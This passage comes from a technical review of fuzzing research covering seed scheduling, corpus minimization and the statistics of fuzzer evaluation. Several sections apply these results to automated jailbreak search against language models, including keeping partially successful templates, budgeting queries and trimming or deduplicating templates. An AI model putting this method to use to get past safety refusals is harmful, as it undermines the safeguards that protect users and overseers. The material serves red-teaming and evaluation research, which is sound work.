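with a reduction for inputs longer than 50,000 bytes. Keeping inputs by fitness alone cost 13 points, and adding fitness to novelty search gained nothing. The size of the loss may depend on this particular formula. A block that runs once adds log₂ 1 = 0 to the sum, so an input with long loops can score highly without reaching anything new.

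Fitness alone was still the best variant on 4 of the 25 programs, each time by a statistically significant margin. On one test of the PHP interpreter, it covered no code beyond what the starting files already covered, yet it was the only variant that found any bugs. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were in that code, behind conditions that take many attempts to satisfy, and that the novelty searches spent their time elsewhere.

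Novelty search can also be too sensitive. AFL found fewer bugs on average when it used its hit-count buckets than when it kept only inputs that took a new edge. The buckets can fill the corpus with near-duplicates. The effect depended heavily on the program, with hit counts doing better on six programs and edges alone on five. On another set of 22 programs, hit counts had a slightly higher coverage score (99.63 against 97.99).

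For energy, the random variant ignored all the information AFL had collected about a seed and drew a random number between AFL's lowest possible score, 25, and its highest, 1,600. It had the best average, but it was the outright best on only three programs, and only the result on PHP was statistically significant. AFL's formula did better on FFmpeg, a slow and complex video tool. These results suggest that the formula had no clear advantage over random numbers on these mostly small and medium-sized programs. Always using the minimum was clearly worse, so the total amount of energy did matter.

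This weakens many studies of energy that used AFL as their only baseline, since a new formula can beat AFL without beating random scores. AFLFast's original comparison has the same weakness. Fioraldi and colleagues recommend that future studies include random and constant scores as baselines.

Mutating the newest seed first scored seven points higher than AFL's oldest-first order. It helped on seven programs, significantly on two of them, but did worse than both other orders on two more. The type of input does not explain the difference, since newest-first did better on PHP and worse on mruby, and both read source code. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest alternating between the two orders for the first few hours, then staying with the better one. Even with 20 trials, most differences across their nine experiments were not statistically significant.

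### T-Scheduler against 11 other schedulers

A scheduler can also learn during the run which seeds to choose. Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2024) present T-Scheduler, which does this, in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*. Like EcoFuzz, it treats scheduling as a bandit problem, but its slot machines are edges of the program instead of seeds.

T-Scheduler chooses seeds by Thompson sampling. For each edge k, it stores two counts that start at 1. The count αₖ rises when AFL++ keeps an input that takes the edge, and βₖ rises when AFL++ discards one. To choose a seed, T-Scheduler draws a random number for every edge from the distribution Beta(αₖ, βₖ). The average draw is αₖ/(αₖ + βₖ), and the draws vary less as the counts grow. An edge with little data therefore gets a high draw occasionally, and T-Scheduler can then gather more data on it.

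The draws alone would lead back to the same few seeds, so T-Scheduler multiplies each one by a correction for rarity, whose average value is

(αₖ + βₖ) / (αₖ² + αₖ + βₖ).

It then mutates the favourite seed for the edge with the highest product. Suppose AFL++ has kept 10 of 100 inputs that took one edge, and 1 of 10 that took another. Both edges have the same success rate, but the products average about 0.05 and 0.125, so the rarer edge has the advantage.

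Luo and colleagues built T-Scheduler into AFL++ without changing AFL++'s rule for which inputs to keep. They compared three variants of T-Scheduler with 11 other schedulers on 35 programs, in ten 72-hour trials. Sixteen of the programs came from Magma, a benchmark of real software with known bugs added, and they used the other 19 to measure coverage. The other schedulers included AFLFast's six schedules, which AFL++ offers as options.

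| Schedule | Bugs found, added up over ten trials | Different bugs found | Best or joint best coverage (of 19 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High constant (EXPLOIT) | 441 | 59 | 5 |
| Low constant (EXPLORE) | 454 | 63 | 3 |
| Exponential (FAST) | 472 | 63 | 5 |
| Cut-off exponential (COE) | 459 | 65 | 16 |
| Linear (LINEAR) | 408 | 61 | 2 |
| Quadratic (QUAD) | 393 | 54 | 2 |
| T-Scheduler with random draws for rarity | 477 | 65 | 5 |
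| T-Scheduler without the rarity correction | 468 | 62 | 13 |

The best version of T-Scheduler found 47.7 bugs per trial and FAST found 47.2, a difference of about 1%. FAST found 7% more than the high constant that AFL originally used. These small margins can't be compared directly with AFLFast's sevenfold and 19-fold speed-ups, because a count after 72 hours doesn't reflect how early each bug was found, and slower schedules have had time to catch up.

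The schedules ranked differently on coverage. The cut-off exponential schedule was best or joint best on 16 programs, while the version of T-Scheduler that found the most bugs did no better than AFL's old constant schedule. Two other research fuzzers, K-Scheduler and TortoiseFuzz, found far fewer bugs (176 and 238). Scheduling alone does not explain their results, because both build on the original AFL and lack AFL++'s other improvements, and K-Scheduler could not run on two software packages.

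The schedules also found partly different bugs. FAST found five that neither version of T-Scheduler in the table found, and T-Scheduler with the rarity correction found four that neither FAST nor the other version found. Late in the runs, T-Scheduler triggered three memory errors that FAST missed, all in functions that FAST's inputs had often reached. FAST gives little energy to common paths on the assumption that testing them further will reveal little, which was wrong in these cases.

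T-Scheduler needs more computation than FAST to make its choices. The version with the rarity correction spent 74 minutes of a 24-hour run on scheduling, while FAST spent less than two. Far more computation per choice would be acceptable in a jailbreak search, because each attempt involves at least one call to a large model.

### Comparisons from 2026

T-Scheduler's designers ran the comparison above themselves. As a small outside check, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRare*, ran AFL++, AFLFast, EcoFuzz, Entropic, T-Scheduler and a fuzzer that schedules mutation operators on eight programs, with ten trials each. T-Scheduler reached a higher median coverage than AFL++ on four of the eight. Ma and colleagues present these figures as context for their own work, not as a ranking, but the even split gives little reason to think T-Scheduler is better in general.

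Ma and colleagues' own fuzzer, AdaRare, uses recent results to choose among several profiles every five seconds. Each profile sets how strongly the fuzzer prefers favourites and new seeds, its energy rule and two mutation settings. On five programs, they compared this guided choice with random choice, rotation and a version that held the feedback fixed. Guided choice had the higher median coverage in all 15 comparisons, and 13 of the differences were statistically significant. Feedback can therefore beat random choice when it controls several settings at once. The experiments did not establish that AdaRare's extra attention to rare behaviour had any effect of its own.

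Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed which seeds AFL++ could choose from in *RandSet*. They found that on FuzzBench programs, AFL++ picks a seed by weighted random choice from its whole corpus in 98% of rounds. In each round, RandSet shuffles the corpus and goes through it once, keeping a seed only if it reaches a point that no seed already kept reaches, counting only points that border unexplored code. It then mutates the newest seed in this small subset.

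In ten 24-hour runs on each of 19 FuzzBench programs, RandSet's coverage was on average 3.6% higher than AFL++'s. On Magma, RandSet triggered 48 bugs and AFL++ triggered 41. RandSet uses a small pool of inputs that keeps changing. When Xie and colleagues instead restricted AFL++ to its fixed set of favourites, coverage on the FuzzBench programs fell below that of normal AFL++.

### When attempts are expensive

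The choice of seed matters more when a fuzzer can visit only a few. K-Scheduler, introduced by She, Shah and Jana (2022) in *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis*, ranks seeds by their position in a map of the routes execution can take through the program. Its lead over other schedulers for LibFuzzer was larger in the first hour than over the full 24 hours. Its lead over other schedulers for AFL was smaller than for LibFuzzer. She and colleagues attribute this to AFL going through its queue many times in a day, which gives nearly every seed frequent turns whatever the order. A jailbreak search limited to 500 queries can't go through its queue many times, so a good order should help it more than it helps AFL.

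*Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) tests seed choice at a much higher price per attempt. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 works on each seed at a cost of about $19 to $22, so $1,000 pays for around 50 seeds. Choosing a diverse set of seeds gave a 99% approval rate for the test scenarios, compared with 90% for choosing at random and 83% for choosing the newest first. It also had the lowest cost per seed, but it did not find more bugs. With so few seeds, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

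The best rule can also depend on the measure of success. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) compares four ways to choose seeds in a fuzzer that works on social media posts. Always taking the seed with the highest priority succeeded on the most posts. Choosing seeds at random, weighted by priority, succeeded on fewer posts, but its slowest success took fewer iterations.

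### The keep rule compared with the schedule

None of these experiments varies the keep rule and the schedule together, so they cannot show exactly how much each contributes. In the tests by Fioraldi and colleagues, the fuzzer lost 13 points without novelty search but none when random numbers replaced AFL's energy formula. The schedule can still matter, since minimum energy lost nine points and newest-first order gained seven. The evidence favours getting the keep rule right first, then avoiding very low energy, and only then refining the energy formula.

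The successful schedulers also depend on which inputs the fuzzer keeps. AFLFast, T-Scheduler and RandSet all choose among seeds that novelty search has already saved, so none of them can return to a discarded input. In the "bad!" example, too, keeping partial successes reduced the number of attempts far more than the better schedule did.

This suggests that a jailbreak search that keeps only successes in its pool gives up what helped AFL most. Suppose a jailbreak needs two separate changes to a template, and each mutation has an independent 1 in 50 chance of making each change. If the search keeps only successes, one mutation must make both changes, which takes 2,500 attempts on average. If the first change alone turns a refusal into a partial answer, and the search keeps that template and mutates it next, the average falls to 50 + 50 = 100. With a budget of 500 queries, the chance of success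 rises from 18% to more than 99%.

The benefit should be largest on well-defended models, where successes are rare and a success-only pool hardly grows. On weakly defended models, even a success-only pool fills quickly, so the keep rule should matter less. The PHP result also suggests that if most jailbreaks are close to the starting templates, a search that keeps mutating those templates may do better than one that explores.

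The benefit also depends on what the search counts as new behaviour. If it counts every reworded refusal or lucky reply, the pool will fill with useless templates.

The fuzzing evidence for this prediction is indirect, because Fioraldi and colleagues tested a fitness score, not a rule that keeps only crashing inputs. A direct test on language models would change only the rule for which inputs to keep, with the same starting templates, mutation operators, schedule, judge and total number of queries in both arms.

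## Experiments on starting seeds and corpus minimization

Schedules and keep rules have no effect until a fuzzer has something to mutate. For AFL this is one or more starting files, and for LLM-Fuzzer it was 77 templates. Preparing these inputs can involve three separate operations:

- Choosing the initial seeds means deciding which inputs the fuzzer gets before the run begins.
- Corpus minimization drops whole inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so that a smaller corpus preserves the coverage of the larger one. A fuzzer can do this once before the run or repeatedly during it.
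- Trimming shortens a single input while preserving what that input makes the program do. The number of inputs stays the same.

Writers on fuzzing use "minimization" both for dropping files from a corpus and for shortening the files themselves, which is partly why the two operations are easy to confuse. In experiments, dropping files has mostly helped, but shortening them has often hurt.

### Corpus minimization as a set-cover problem

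Corpus minimization looks for the smallest subset of seeds that together cover every edge the whole corpus covers. This is known as the set-cover problem. *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) traces its use in fuzzing to a 2010 report by Abdelnur and colleagues.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Most tools use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly takes the seed that covers the most edges not yet covered. Consider an invented corpus of five seeds that cover six edges:

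| Seed | Edges covered | File size |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1, 2, 3 | 40 KB |
| S2 | 4, 5, 6 | 40 KB |
| S3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 KB |
| S4 | 1, 2 | 2 KB |
| S5 | 5, 6 | 3 KB |

The greedy algorithm takes S3 first, because it covers four edges. Edges 1 and 6 remain, and no single seed covers both. S1 and S4 each add edge 1, while S2 and S5 each add edge 6. If the algorithm breaks these ties in favour of smaller files, it ends with S3, S4 and S5. This is one more seed than necessary, since S1 and S2 together cover all six edges.

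With m edges, the greedy algorithm selects at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m times as many seeds as the smallest set that covers every edge. For six edges this factor is 2.45, so the algorithm selects at most four seeds here.

The best set of seeds also depends on what the user wants to minimize. S1 and S2 form the set with the fewest files, but they take up 80 KB, while S3, S4 and S5 take up only 10 KB. A weighted version of the problem minimizes total size instead of the number of files. Users of a tool called OptiMin can also weight seeds by running time, according to documentation hosted by Android.

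Herrera and colleagues built OptiMin to minimize corpora exactly. It uses a general-purpose solver to leave out as many seeds as possible, or as much total file size if the user chooses, while keeping every edge covered. On real corpora this took 141 seconds on average. The greedy algorithm's sets were on average only five files larger than OptiMin's, much closer to the minimum than its theoretical bound guarantees.

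### afl-cmin and afl-tmin

AFL comes with one tool for dropping files and another for shortening them. The first, afl-cmin, finds a smaller set of files with equivalent edge coverage, according to Google's *american fuzzy lop* (2019), the documentation in AFL's code repository. It finds the smallest file that covers each edge, then builds its set greedily from those files. In the example above, it would choose S3, S4 and S5.

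afl-cmin also treats each hit-count bucket of an edge as a separate thing to cover. Take the program that reads records in a loop, and a corpus of files with one, two, three, four, five and nine records. Any file with at least two records uses all three edges, so a tool that looks only at edges would keep a single file. afl-cmin would keep five, because the loop edge falls into a different bucket in each of them, and would drop only the file with one record. In the tests by Herrera and colleagues, afl-cmin's sets were on average eight times as large as those of Minset, a greedy tool that looks only at edges.

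afl-tmin takes one file and tries to make it simpler. If the original file crashes the program, the simpler version must crash it too. If not, the simpler version must follow the same execution path. AFL also trims seeds automatically before mutating them. It deletes a block of bytes, runs the shorter file, and keeps the deletion if the coverage map has not changed.

Google advises users to start with files under 1 KB if possible, and to use several files only if they are functionally different. For example, fifty holiday photos are no better than one for testing an image library.

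### Experiments on the starting corpus

*Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (Rebert, Cha and colleagues, 2014) compared six seed selection algorithms. The experiments used more than 650 CPU-days and found 240 bugs in eight applications. The choice of algorithm could greatly increase the number of bugs found, but the selection method in Peach, an established fuzzer, might do no better than choosing files at random.

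Herrera and colleagues report that, in the same study, the unweighted greedy algorithm produced the smallest sets, but fuzzing found the most bugs with sets from an algorithm based on Peach's tool. That tool does not compute a minimum cover or anything with a proven bound. Rebert and colleagues used a black-box fuzzer, so their starting files probably mattered more than they would for AFL, which adds seeds during the run.

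Herrera and colleagues repeated the comparison with coverage-guided fuzzers. They collected 2.9 million files in 14 formats, mostly from the internet, and removed duplicates and files over 300 KB, which left about a million. They then tested seven kinds of starting corpus on 21 programs, with 30 trials of 18 hours for each combination. They ran AFL on all the programs and AFL++ on 15.

The results for Poppler, a library that reads PDF files, show most of the general pattern. The table gives AFL's results, including the average time to find two of Poppler's known bugs. A trial that missed a bug counts as 18 hours.

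| Starting corpus | Files | Code covered | Bug JCH207 | Bug AAH052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 99,986 | 36.0% | never found | never found |
| One minimal PDF | 1 | 1.5% | 15 seconds | never found |
| Files supplied with the benchmark | 392 | 41.1% | 5 minutes | 0.8 hours |
| Minset | 237 | 41.4% | 8 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| afl-cmin | 2,273 | 41.1% | 67 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| OptiMin, smallest total size | 222 | 41.3% | 8 minutes | 4.5 hours |
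| OptiMin, preferring high hit counts | 510 | 41.4% | 18 minutes | 8.1 hours |

Starting with the full collection did badly because the fuzzer ran out of time before it could get through all the files. On Guetzli, a slow image compressor, AFL ran 0.84 executions per second with the full collection of 120,000 images. One pass would have taken about 40 hours, so the 18-hour trials ended before AFL had mutated anything. With the minimized sets, which had at most 463 files, AFL ran two to five executions per second and could finish a pass in four minutes or less. It found the bug with every minimized set but never with the full collection.

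Large collections also contain many files that exercise the same code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, had 62,726 starting files for Suricata, a network security program. About half were exact copies of others, and afl-cmin reduced the remaining 31,234 to 145. Without minimization, a fuzzer that visits each file in turn would spend nearly all of its energy on redundant files.

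The minimal starting files ran quickly and exposed 21 of their 41 bugs at least as quickly as any other corpus. But they missed more bugs than any other corpus, and AFL covered about half as much code with them on average. Random mutations rarely build a complex file format from almost nothing. On Guetzli, AFL reached 229 executions per second from a minimal file but never found the bug.

A smaller experiment on readelf, a tool that reads compiled programs, isolates this effect. AFLFast covered less than 1% of the code when started with a string of ordinary characters and about 38% when started with one valid file. This may help explain why neither AFL nor AFLFast crashed readelf in Böhme and colleagues' tests, which began with an empty file.

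Starting from valid files can also make a bug harder to find. One bug in libtiff, an image library, occurs only when a list inside the file loops back on itself. AFL found it in 11 of 30 trials when starting from an empty file, never from the full collection or the Minset files, and once from each of the other sets. Herrera and colleagues suspect that mutations broke the lists in valid images, while AFL could build a malformed list from scratch. They recommend an extra run with an empty file to find shallow bugs quickly.

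The minimization tools produced corpora of very different sizes, but the bugs found and coverage reached did not differ significantly. A corpus of 2,273 PDFs performed about as well as one of 222. Starting from minimized corpora, AFL also found two Poppler bugs that the seven fuzzers in Magma's original evaluation had missed, although it did not find them in most trials.

These experiments show that a few hundred varied files work better than 100,000, but not that preserving coverage is the reason. Herrera and colleagues did not test a random selection of, say, 237 PDFs, which the fuzzer would have worked through just as quickly. The files supplied with the Magma benchmark, which were not chosen by set cover, exposed more of its bugs than any minimized set. That result overstates their advantage, because they included regression tests that trigger three of the bugs without any mutation. Starting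 a jailbreak search with templates known to work can inflate its results in the same way, unless researchers report how often those templates succeed unchanged.

Minimization can also discard useful seeds. AFL found one bug in the libxml2 library after 8.7 hours on average when it started with the full collection of XML files, but it never found that bug with any of the four minimized sets. Herrera and colleagues compare minimization by code coverage to lossy compression, because it can drop program states that edge coverage does not record.

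### Culling and trimming during a run

A fuzzer's corpus grows quickly even if it starts small, so AFL skips most seeds outside a set of favourites that together cover every edge found so far. This is called culling, although AFL keeps the seeds it skips.

Fioraldi and colleagues tested culling on their 25 programs, again scoring each variant by the bugs it found. AFL scored 87.00, and a variant without culling scored 81.94. The best score, 90.14, went to a variant that still favoured a covering subset but chose it without preferring small, fast inputs. Culling therefore helped on average, while preferring small, fast inputs seems to have lowered the score slightly.

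The second difference is less certain, since it was statistically significant on only two programs, one of them mruby, an interpreter for a programming language. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that more complex inputs put the program into states, such as high loop counts, that edge coverage misses but later discoveries depend on. Culling had mixed effects. Without it, AFL found significantly more bugs in Poppler and in one test of PHP. In Grok, an image library, AFL without culling got stuck on near-identical inputs and found only two bugs instead of six.

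Trimming was more clearly harmful. AFL scored 88.81 with its automatic trimming and 99.25 without it. The variant without trimming was best on eight programs, significantly so on five, and all five read structured input. Deleting bytes from a PDF usually makes it invalid, which changes the coverage, so AFL runs the shorter file and then has to reject it. Fioraldi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to this wasted time. Their experiment did not test running afl-tmin once beforehand, which would not take time from the search.

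Stricter culling would let the fuzzer choose only from the reduced set. Besides restricting AFL++ to its favourites, Xie and colleagues tried a greedy set cover and a run of afl-cmin every five minutes. On the FuzzBench programs, these two also had lower average coverage than normal AFL++. On Magma, the greedy cover triggered 38 bugs and the favourites 39, against 41 for normal AFL++ (afl-cmin was incompatible with the benchmark). These gaps are small for five runs, but they are in the same direction as the coverage results. When discoveries stop, a fixed rule keeps selecting the same few seeds, so the fuzzer mutates them repeatedly. RandSet avoids this by drawing a new subset each round.

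The greedy cover did better on 15 larger and slower programs, where it reached more coverage than normal AFL++. RandSet led AFL++ by an average of 16.6% on these programs and the greedy cover by 9.5%. As with K-Scheduler, the choice of seeds seems to matter more when the fuzzer gets through fewer of them.

### Duplicates and length in jailbreak search

Minimization helps a fuzzer because duplicates waste energy and because large files and large corpora are slow to process. The point about duplicates also applies well to prompts. If a search divides 500 queries equally among 77 templates, each gets six or seven. If the templates contain only 20 distinct approaches, keeping one of each raises the share to 25. The gain is limited, however, because a pool of 77 templates has far less redundancy to remove than Suricata's 62,726 files. Near-duplicates also have some value when replies vary at random,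 because trying two similar templates is like trying one of them twice.

The argument about speed is weaker for jailbreak search. A longer template makes every query more expensive, but the reply, the judge and often a mutating model also add to the cost. Suppose an 800-token template gets a 500-token reply, and a reply token costs five times as much as a prompt token. Halving the template then cuts the cost of the query by about 12%, before counting the judge. When fuzzing Guetzli, by contrast, AFL ran the full seed collection too slowly to begin mutating at all.

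Length may also be part of why a template works. A long scenario or a series of examples could influence the model in a way that a short version does not, just as mruby's more complex inputs reached states that the small ones missed. Shortening a template is safe only if the search can check that nothing important has changed, which is much harder than AFL's comparison of two coverage maps. Suppose a template succeeds on 18 of 20 requests, and the search accepts any shorter version that does at least as well. A cut that lowers the true success rate from 90% to 80% would still pass about one time in five, so a search that accepts several cuts could gradually weaken its template undetected. Testing ten cuts this way would also take 200 queries.

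Dropping whole templates raises a different problem, because set cover needs a list of things to cover and there is no agreed list for language models. Categories of behaviour might eventually serve as one. The simplest list available now is the requests on which at least one template has succeeded. A search could then keep the fewest templates that together succeed on all of those requests. Trying 77 templates once on each of 100 requests would take 7,700 queries, and some of the recorded successes would be luck.

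More importantly, a seed is valuable for what its mutations might achieve, but this list records only what the templates already achieve. The two may be closely related when the target model is weak. If the model refuses almost everything, though, the list would contain almost nothing to cover, and minimization would discard nearly all the templates, including any that were one mutation away from working.

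## Audits and benchmarks of fuzzing research

Many recent fuzzing experiments, including those by Fioraldi et al., Herrera et al. and Luo et al., run each fuzzer at least ten times on programs with known bugs. Few researchers did this before 2018. That year, Klees et al. audited published fuzzing experiments and found problems in all of them. They also reran AFL and AFLFast and showed that such problems could reverse a conclusion.

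### The 2018 audit

Klees and colleagues collected 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzing. They examined each paper's baseline fuzzer, target programs, performance measure, settings (such as seeds and time limit) and treatment of randomness.

Randomness was handled least carefully in these papers. Seventeen did not mention the number of trials, which probably means each fuzzer ran once. Of the 15 with repeated runs, 12 compared averages without reporting how much the runs varied. None used a statistical test to compare fuzzers. Nineteen papers used starting seeds they did not describe. The median number of real programs tested was seven.

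The reruns used more than 50,000 CPU-hours, with at least 30 trials of 24 hours in most settings. The targets were nm, objdump and c++filt from binutils, the image converter gif2png and the video tool FFmpeg. The reruns tested whether different experimental choices lead to different conclusions about AFL and AFLFast. They were not a replication of AFLFast's original evaluation, because AFL had by then adopted some of AFLFast's ideas.

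Results varied widely between runs. On nm, the median number of crashes found was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast, but one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800. A researcher who ran each fuzzer only once could therefore have concluded that AFL was better.

Medians can also mislead. On gif2png, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and AFL found a median of 39, but this 31% gain was not statistically significant even with 30 trials per fuzzer.

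### The Mann-Whitney test and A12

Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the fuzzers were equally good. Suppose two fuzzers run four times each and find these numbers of bugs:

- New fuzzer: 6, 9, 10, 12
- Old fuzzer: 4, 5, 7, 8

Comparing every new result with every old one gives 16 pairs. The new fuzzer's result is higher in 14 of them, because its 6 is higher than only 4 and 5, while its other three results are higher than all four old ones. This count is the statistic U. If the fuzzers were equally good, every way of dividing the eight results into two groups of four would be equally likely. Of the 70 ways, 8 are at least as lopsided as this one, in either direction, so the p-value is 8/70, or about 0.11. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so four trials per fuzzer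 are not enough here to establish that the new one is better.

The test uses only the order of the results, so replacing the 12 with 1,200 would not change the p-value. This is useful in fuzzing because a few runs often have extreme results. But with three trials per fuzzer, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results between the two fuzzers. Even if every result from one fuzzer is higher than every result from the other, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, an audit of later fuzzing research, that the test can never confirm a difference at the 5% level with so few runs.

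To measure the size of a difference, which a p-value does not do, researchers often use the Vargha-Delaney A12 statistic. It is U divided by the number of pairs, with ties counting as half a win. Here it is 14/16, or 0.875, so a random run of the new fuzzer has an estimated 87.5% chance of beating a random run of the old one. A value of 0.5 means no difference. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) gives 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 as the usual thresholds for small, medium and large effects. The estimated effect in this example is therefore large, but four trials of each fuzzer are too few to confirm it.

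A12 measures how often one fuzzer beats another, not by how much. A fuzzer that covers 10,001 edges in every run has an A12 of 1 against a fuzzer that always covers 10,000.

Comparing many fuzzers also raises the risk of false positives. Eleven fuzzers form 55 pairs, so even if all were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would produce nearly three "significant" differences on average. Schloegel and colleagues recommend first testing whether the fuzzers differ at all, then comparing pairs with a correction for the number of comparisons.

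### How seeds and time limits changed the winner

AFLFast's original evaluation started from an empty file. Klees and colleagues repeated this and also ran tests starting from one small valid file for each program. The table gives median crashes after 24 hours, with an asterisk where the two fuzzers differed significantly.

| Program | Empty file: AFL | Empty file: AFLFast | Valid file: AFL | Valid file: AFLFast |
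|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239* | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29* | 5 | 6* |
| c++filt | 540.5 | 1,400* | 572.5 | 1,364* |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129* |

With a valid file as the seed, AFLFast's large lead on nm disappeared and its lead on objdump shrank to one crash. On c++filt, the choice of seed made little difference. An experiment with only one kind of seed would not have shown how much AFLFast's advantage depends on the combination of program and seed.

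The time limit also affected which fuzzer did better. In another test on nm, both fuzzers started from three sampled files. After six hours, no AFL run had found a crash, while AFLFast's median was four. After 24 hours, AFL led 14 to 8. Both differences were highly significant, so more six-hour runs would only have increased confidence in a ranking that had reversed by 24 hours. Eleven of the 32 papers limited at least some runs to six hours or less.

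### From 57,142 crashes to nine fixes

All these figures count AFL's "unique" crashes, many of which can come from one bug. AFL treats a crash as unique if it takes an edge that no earlier crash took, or if it misses an edge that every earlier crash took.

To measure the overcounting, Klees and colleagues replayed the 57,142 unique crashes from their c++filt runs on 812 later versions of the program. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change fixed. They checked by hand that each change fixed only one bug. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes. Another 98 inputs still crashed the latest version, and four stopped crashing the program for reasons the researchers could not explain.

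Counting bugs instead of unique crashes weakened the case for AFLFast. On c++filt, AFLFast found far more unique crashes than AFL (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not quite significant (p = 0.066).

Many papers instead grouped crashes by stack hash, a fingerprint of the function calls that were active when the program crashed. This reduced the overcounting, but the nine bugs still produced 595 hashes. About 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one cause, so discarding crashes with repeated hashes could hide a bug. Only two inputs triggered one of the bugs, and both shared their hashes with other crashes.

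The bugs also differed greatly in how easy they were to find. One bug accounted for 31,103 crashes. Every run found the same three bugs, but none found all nine. So a fuzzer that finds 101 crashes instead of 100 may have found a new bug or just another duplicate. This analysis covers one program, and the ratio of crashes to bugs may be very different for others.

### Trials that reach the time limit

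Researchers can avoid counting crashes by recording how long each fuzzer takes to find a known bug, but many trials end before the fuzzer finds it. Statisticians call these results censored because a trial that stops after 24 hours shows only that the fuzzer needed more than 24 hours to find the bug.

In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, a paper on fuzzers that aim at one chosen part of a program, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue that the Mann-Whitney test cannot properly account for trials that time out. If a researcher records every such trial as 24 hours, the test treats them as ties, whether the fuzzer needed another minute or another month. Averages calculated this way, such as those for Poppler's bugs in the seed experiments by Herrera and colleagues, are also too low.

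Kim and colleagues recommend survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) apply it to fuzzing, using the Kaplan-Meier estimator to calculate the probability that a bug is still undiscovered at each moment.

Suppose five trials have a 24-hour limit. Three find the bug, after 2, 5 and 9 hours. A server fault stops another at 6 hours, and the last reaches the limit without finding it. At 2 hours, one of the five trials finds the bug, so the estimated probability that a trial has not yet found it falls to 4/5. At 5 hours, one of the remaining four finds it, and the estimate falls to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6. The interrupted trial drops out at 6 hours without changing the estimate. At 9 hours, one of the last two trials finds the bug, and the estimate falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3, where it stays until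 the limit. This method uses the information from each trial for as long as it ran. Treating all five end times as discovery times would give an average of 9.2 hours, which is too low because two trials stopped before finding the bug. Those two trials are censored, meaning that their discovery times are known only to be later than their end times. A jailbreak search that uses up its query budget without success is censored in the same way.

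Fisher's exact test is a simpler method that works if the only question is whether a fuzzer finds the bug within the limit. Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, with the odds ratio as the measure of effect size.

### Rankings on Magma and LAVA-M

Magma was one response to the call by Klees and colleagues for a benchmark with known bugs. To build it, Hazimeh and colleagues put 118 real, previously fixed bugs back into seven programs. They added a small check for each bug that records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it meets the conditions that trigger the bug, so researchers don't have to guess which bug caused a crash.

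Seven fuzzers each ran ten times on every target, for 24 hours and again for seven days. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and a variant of AFL with white-box analysis performed similarly on most programs. Their average bug counts differed, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The leading fuzzer depended on the length of the runs. Honggfuzz, which gives feedback on partial matches when a program compares strings, triggered bugs fastest in the 24-hour runs. In the seven-day runs, MOpt-AFL, which learns how often to use each mutation operator, triggered 11 additional bugs after the first day, none of which Honggfuzz triggered. A developer who fuzzes overnight and one who fuzzes for weeks may therefore reasonably choose different tools.

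A benchmark with known bugs can still be a poor test. LAVA-M consists of four small programs with artificial bugs, each triggered when part of the input matches a particular "magic" value. A LAVA-M score therefore mostly measures whether a fuzzer has a technique for matching magic values. In tests by Hazimeh and colleagues on `who`, the program that contains 94% of the bugs, AFL++ triggered 819 bugs and Honggfuzz triggered 750, while each of the other five fuzzers triggered one.

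### FuzzBench and the properties of benchmarks

Google's FuzzBench compares fuzzers mainly by code coverage. Wolff and colleagues describe a FuzzBench experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs in which most fuzzers had an average rank between 4.5 and 6.5. Individual programs often had clear winners, but the average ranks did not show these large differences.

They investigated what those differences depend on. In one example, four fuzzers tested lcms, a colour-management library, starting from seeds that LibFuzzer had generated in earlier runs. AFL++ came first and LibFuzzer last. When the seeds came from AFL instead, Entropic came first, LibFuzzer second and AFL last. The probability that a random AFL run beat a random LibFuzzer run fell from 85% to under 1%. A likely reason is that a fuzzer gains little from seeds that resemble what it would have generated itself.

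In their main experiment, Wolff and colleagues ran the same four fuzzers on 11 programs, with 24 trials of 24 hours for each pairing of fuzzer and program. For each trial, they drew a new random starting corpus and gave it to all four fuzzers. They used regression to estimate how each fuzzer's rank changed with the properties of the program and corpus. Moving from the smallest program to the largest improved AFL++'s rank by about one place and worsened LibFuzzer's by about one, which is a substantial change among four fuzzers. AFL's rank improved when the starting corpus already covered more code. Entropic's rank did not depend significantly on any property they measured.

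The effects also varied between programs. Starting with more coverage helped AFL++ relative to Entropic on an image library but hurt it on a library that captures network traffic. The regression shows that benchmark properties matter, but with only 11 programs, it can't reliably predict which fuzzer will do better on a new one.

Developers may also start optimizing their fuzzers for a popular benchmark. AFL++ went through more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years, and critics worried that its developers were tuning it to FuzzBench's programs. Klees and colleagues had suggested guarding against this with a benchmark that changes regularly.

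### Coverage as a proxy for finding bugs

Coverage has practical advantages over bug counts. Every run produces a coverage figure, even if the program has no bugs to find, while bug counts are often too small to show real differences between fuzzers. Coverage is also relevant to finding bugs, because a fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code it never executes.

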